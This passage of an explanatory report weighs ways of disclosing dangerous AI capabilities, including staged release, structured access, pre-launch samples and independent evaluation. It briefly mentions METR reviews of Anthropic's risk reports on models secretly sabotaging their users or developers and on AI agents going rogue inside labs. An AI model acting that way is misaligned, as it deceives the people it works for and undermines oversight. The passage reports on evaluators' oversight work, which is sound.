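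Wittmann and colleagues published their conclusions after the update but put the sensitive data and some details of the methods under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material and reviews researchers' applications for access. *Science* accepted this arrangement, although journals normally expect authors to share what others need to check a result.

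The AI design tools were already public, so anyone with the necessary skill could have found the same weakness. The team withheld the news that the weakness existed and the examples that would have made it easy to exploit. Unlike Project Glasswing's approach, withholding such information can still work after a capability has spread, as long as few attackers have noticed what the capability can do. It would do little against voice cloning, because fraudsters already know how useful cloned voices are.

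The update also reached only companies that screen their orders. A customer can avoid the improved software by ordering from a company that doesn't screen, just as someone making fake images can avoid a watermark by using a generator that doesn't add one.

### A result in cryptography

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to publish in full the results an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one of the four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Outside cryptographers reviewed the findings before the company released them.

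The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size *n*, a typical example is

2^((log₂ n)²).

If *n* is 1,024, this comes to 2^100 steps, compared with 2^30 for *n*³ and 2^1,024 for 2^*n*. An algorithm of this kind may therefore be a serious theoretical advance and still be impractical.

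In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency NIST announced on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

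Publishing in full carried less risk here than in the software cases because the attack breaks no standard in use and needs a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have. Cryptographers also have to see a proof before they can tell which systems it affects. NIST had published the new standards in 2024, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, so defenders have an alternative if the attack improves.

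In the same week, governments handled another discovery differently. US officials urged organizations to switch to replacement encryption faster because of unpublished findings about the encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said those findings were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials could tell everyone what to do without revealing the weakness because the replacement already existed. The switch will still take years, and it cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored.

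### How media detection compares

Software, biology and cryptography all gave defenders something to do with early knowledge. The table compares them with synthetic media.

| Case | Does a fix exist? | Who can deploy it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a company's own software | Yes, a patch that removes it | The company | Often days or weeks |
| A flaw in open-source software | Yes, once a maintainer writes the patch | The maintainer, then everyone who runs the program | Often months |
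| The PHP flaws | Yes, on the day of the announcement | Whoever runs each web server | Attackers reached unpatched decoys within five days |
| Redesigned toxins in DNA orders | Mostly; about 3% of the likeliest variants still pass | A few software developers and the companies that screen orders | Months, before publication |
| The attack on lattice problems | Current standards are not broken, and a backup is on the way | Standards bodies, then software makers and their customers | Years, but the move had already begun |
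| Fakes from a new generator | Partly; a detector catches some | Platforms, telephone companies, newsrooms and banks, separately | One to six months for a first working detector, and longer to put it into use |

The DNA case is the most similar to media detection because its fix is also a better detector. That detector could miss sequences from future design tools, just as an image detector can miss pictures from the next generator. A software patch doesn't have this problem, because once Mozilla fixes a bug in Firefox, it doesn't matter which AI model an attacker uses to look for it.

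Screening DNA is still easier than screening fake videos, for two reasons. First, anyone who wants a physical toxin this way has to order DNA or make it, so a few companies can check many of the attempts. Someone with a fake video can send it through a messaging service, play it on a call or move to another platform. Second, a DNA supplier can hold an order until a specialist has looked at it and asked the customer what it is for, while a post on X goes up at once and the first correction usually takes hours.

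## Which ways of disclosing a dangerous capability have been proposed?

Since 2019, researchers and companies have proposed several options between publishing a dangerous new generator and keeping it secret. These options differ in what outsiders get, who gets it and when. They also rely on different premises of the argument for publishing: that detectors can learn from what developers publish, that what they learn also applies to attackers' generators, that detectors are ready in time, and that defenders gain more than attackers.

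| Proposal | What outsiders get | Who gets it, and when | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Paper, code and weights | Everyone, at once | All four premises |
| Staged release | Weaker versions first, then the full generator | Everyone, over several months | Lessons from weak versions carry over to strong ones, and defenders use the time |
| Review before publication | The paper, with a discussion of its risks | Everyone, after the review | Reviewers can tell whether attackers or defenders gain more |
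| Structured access | Use of the generator, but not its weights | Users the developer accepts, for as long as it allows | Detectors can learn from output alone, and attackers gain little from restricted use |
| Samples before launch | Output from the generator | Detector builders, before anyone can use the generator | Detectors can learn from samples, and are ready by the launch |
| Result without the method | The news that something is possible | Everyone, while the details go to a few people or nobody | Defenders can act on a warning, and attackers can't easily work out the rest |

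### Publishing everything

Salesforce and two Brown University students published their text generators in full in 2019, partly to help detection. Full publication doesn't restrict open science, and it lets anyone check the developer's claims. The main objection is that it permanently gives attackers a working tool, when most detectors need only samples of the generated text.

OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 strengthened this objection. The Grover team had reported that the best detector for a generator's text was one built from the generator itself. Solaiman and colleagues built detectors for GPT-2's output from GPT-2 and from a RoBERTa model of equivalent capacity, and the RoBERTa detector was consistently more accurate. They suggested that a model that doesn't have to generate text can have a more flexible design. RoBERTa, for example, uses the words on both sides of each word, whereas GPT-2 uses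 only the words before it.

Advocates reply that attackers would soon get an equivalent generator anyway. This argument is most convincing when the generator closely resembles ones already public, but samples from such a generator are also the least useful for training detectors.

### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months so that it could use what it learned from each size to decide on the next. Its partners supplied some of the evidence, including the survey by Cornell University researchers that found the largest version barely more credible than the second largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

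Releasing small versions of a model first gives detector builders the least useful samples first. A detector that Solaiman and colleagues trained on the smallest model's text could tell the largest model's text from human writing about 79% of the time, while one trained on the largest model's text was right 96% of the time. OpenAI avoided this problem by also publishing output from the versions it was still withholding.

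Staged release makes outside researchers wait months to study the full system. A model may also leak before its planned release. According to Solaiman, Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A developer may not know how close its rivals are, either. OpenAI had trouble finding out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, because laboratories usually keep unpublished work private.

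Supporters can answer that a delay can be useful without stopping everyone. Solaiman and colleagues expected their delay to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, not governments. But the delay must also be long enough for defenders to respond. For six well-known generators, the first working detector took one to six months to appear, so a stage of two or three weeks would have been too short for all of them.

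### Reviewing the risks first

Under other proposals, researchers would weigh the dangers of their work before publishing it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, reviewed how other fields handle risky research and identified the practices most worth copying. They recommended regular workshops at major conferences, and new institutions to support release procedures that would otherwise be laborious and prone to error.

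Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more in their papers and routinely discuss the possible consequences of their work. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process to assess papers by risk.

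The extra information in a paper would include what is new in the work, why the researchers did it, what it might lead to and how much computing it used. Readers could use the computing figure to estimate how many other groups could repeat the work, which would help them judge whether attackers would have obtained the capability anyway. For a technique that manipulates video, the Partnership on AI suggests naming legitimate uses, such as film effects, and remedies, such as detectors. Published detectors often fail on new generators, so naming one helps little unless the researchers have tested it on their own output.

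Review restricts open science less than most of the alternatives, because most papers would still appear in full. But it depends on people being able to judge whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In the discussions that informed the recommendations, some researchers felt unable to judge this and others thought it wasn't their job. The Partnership on AI also listed ways its advice could backfire, including a false sense of security and less open inquiry.

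A more basic difficulty is that a company can put a generator online without submitting anything to a conference. In such cases, the Partnership on AI asks researchers to report the same information voluntarily. Salesforce let outside experts review CTRL before its release, but a company in a hurry to launch a product has less reason to do so.

### Letting people use a generator without giving it away

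*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers treat an AI system as a tool people can use under the developer's control, not only as information to share. The developer limits what users can do with the system and prevents them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane thought this would work best for systems that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer has more control over their use.

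Structured access suits detection because researchers can buy the samples that most detectors need. Without the weights, hobbyists cannot make and share altered models like the ones on Civitai that imitate celebrities. But people can still misuse the service itself. The five launches that coincided with jumps in misleading posts on X were all of commercial services, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how well the company polices its users.

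Outside researchers can study only what the company lets them study, and the company can also restrict what they publish. Under OpenAI's 2019 agreement for sharing GPT-2, research partners could use the model only for approved purposes and could not pass it on. They had to report on their progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement tightly limited OpenAI's legal liability but left the partner's unlimited.

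Critics also object that companies will favor researchers they know when granting access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), on the gap in computing power between universities and industry, warns that such programs could deepen existing inequalities in AI research. It recommends a standard procedure for granting access, perhaps set by a public body. Solaiman and colleagues saw the same problem and suggested vetting people once for access to several models, as happens with some genetic data. In the DNA-screening study, a nonprofit, rather than a company with a commercial interest, decides who sees the sensitive material.

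Sharing a model with more partners is fairer but less secure, because each one could leak it. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten partners and 63% with 100. A leak would do less harm if the developer only let partners sample from the model, as OpenAI did with some of its partners.

### Sending samples to detector builders before launch

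Releasing samples carries even less risk, because nobody can generate new fakes with them. OpenAI published samples from the full GPT-2 six months before it released the model, but a developer could also send samples privately to companies and laboratories that build detectors. Those detectors wouldn't need to generalize to other generators, because they would only have to work on the one about to be released.

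The harm to open science is small if the developer later publishes the samples. Otherwise, the chosen detector builders gain an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders cannot check how well the detectors work. A developer could instead build the detector itself, as Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023.

The strongest objection is that attackers will alter the generator once they have it. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detection method based on the original GPT-2 was 83% to 85% accurate on one kind of output, but 76% accurate after they retrained the generator on Amazon reviews. Middlebury's researchers found that retraining GPT-2 on extremist writing made its output much harder for Grover's detector to catch.

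But Grover's detector still almost never flagged human writing, so a few flags were informative. If it flagged 2% of the posts from an altered generator and 0.1% of human posts, a network that published 1,000 generated posts would get about 20 flags, while 1,000 human posts would get about one. A platform could then investigate the network even though the detector missed nearly all of its posts. This wouldn't help someone who receives a single fake phone call. Altering a generator is easiest when its weights are public, so early samples are likely to remain useful for longer when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

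### Announcing a result but not the method

A developer can also announce that a capability exists but withhold the details, much as the Microsoft-led team did with the DNA-screening study. Detector builders may get nothing to train on, but a warning is enough for some defenders, such as a firm that can adopt a call-back rule.

The public then has to trust the announcement. A company could exaggerate a danger to advertise its product, or play one down to avoid regulation. The usual answer is to show the evidence to an independent evaluator, who publishes a judgment. In October, Anthropic adopted this approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It therefore gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI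 models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 under varying terms. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk that models would secretly undermine their users or developers, METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. For its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but did neither.

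Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

These reviews can catch errors. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed because of other evidence, but found that the report itself did not support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few participants, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

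### The redacted METR assessment

In November 2026 METR published a much more consequential assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such acceleration could leave less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, so the public has a strong interest in knowing how large the speedup is. But evidence of how Anthropic achieved it could help other companies move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to staff, internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models between August 12 and October 29. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

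Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

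METR's main analysis of the published benchmark evidence estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out from this analysis alone that Anthropic had barely sped up. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledged that they were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

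Because METR had access, the public still learned something that Anthropic's own report had not disclosed. In August the company had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that a factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

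Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This defense is unusually hard for outsiders to assess, because a company that wanted to protect only its lead, and not the public, would redact much the same material.

About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. She gave three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, can contribute only if they see the evidence.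 And if evaluators publish only conclusions, nobody can tell a rigorous one from a friendly one. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable.

Cotra's first reason conflicts most directly with Anthropic's. Anthropic could describe how it monitors its models, which would help competitors make theirs safer, and withhold how it speeds up its research, which would help them build more powerful models. But METR's question was about speed, so most of its evidence was the kind Anthropic would withhold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

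### What companies and governments require

Companies' own rules allow such redactions. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 commits it to publishing results of its dangerous-capability tests for major releases, but lets it summarize or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company aims to share information privately with government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced.

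Governments have also tried to separate what officials see from what the public sees. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign send safety reports on their most advanced models to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

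The California rule gives readers about as much information as METR's list of redactions did, since they learn where material was removed but not what it said. The European arrangement also lets officials read the withheld material, so someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator can check the conclusions.
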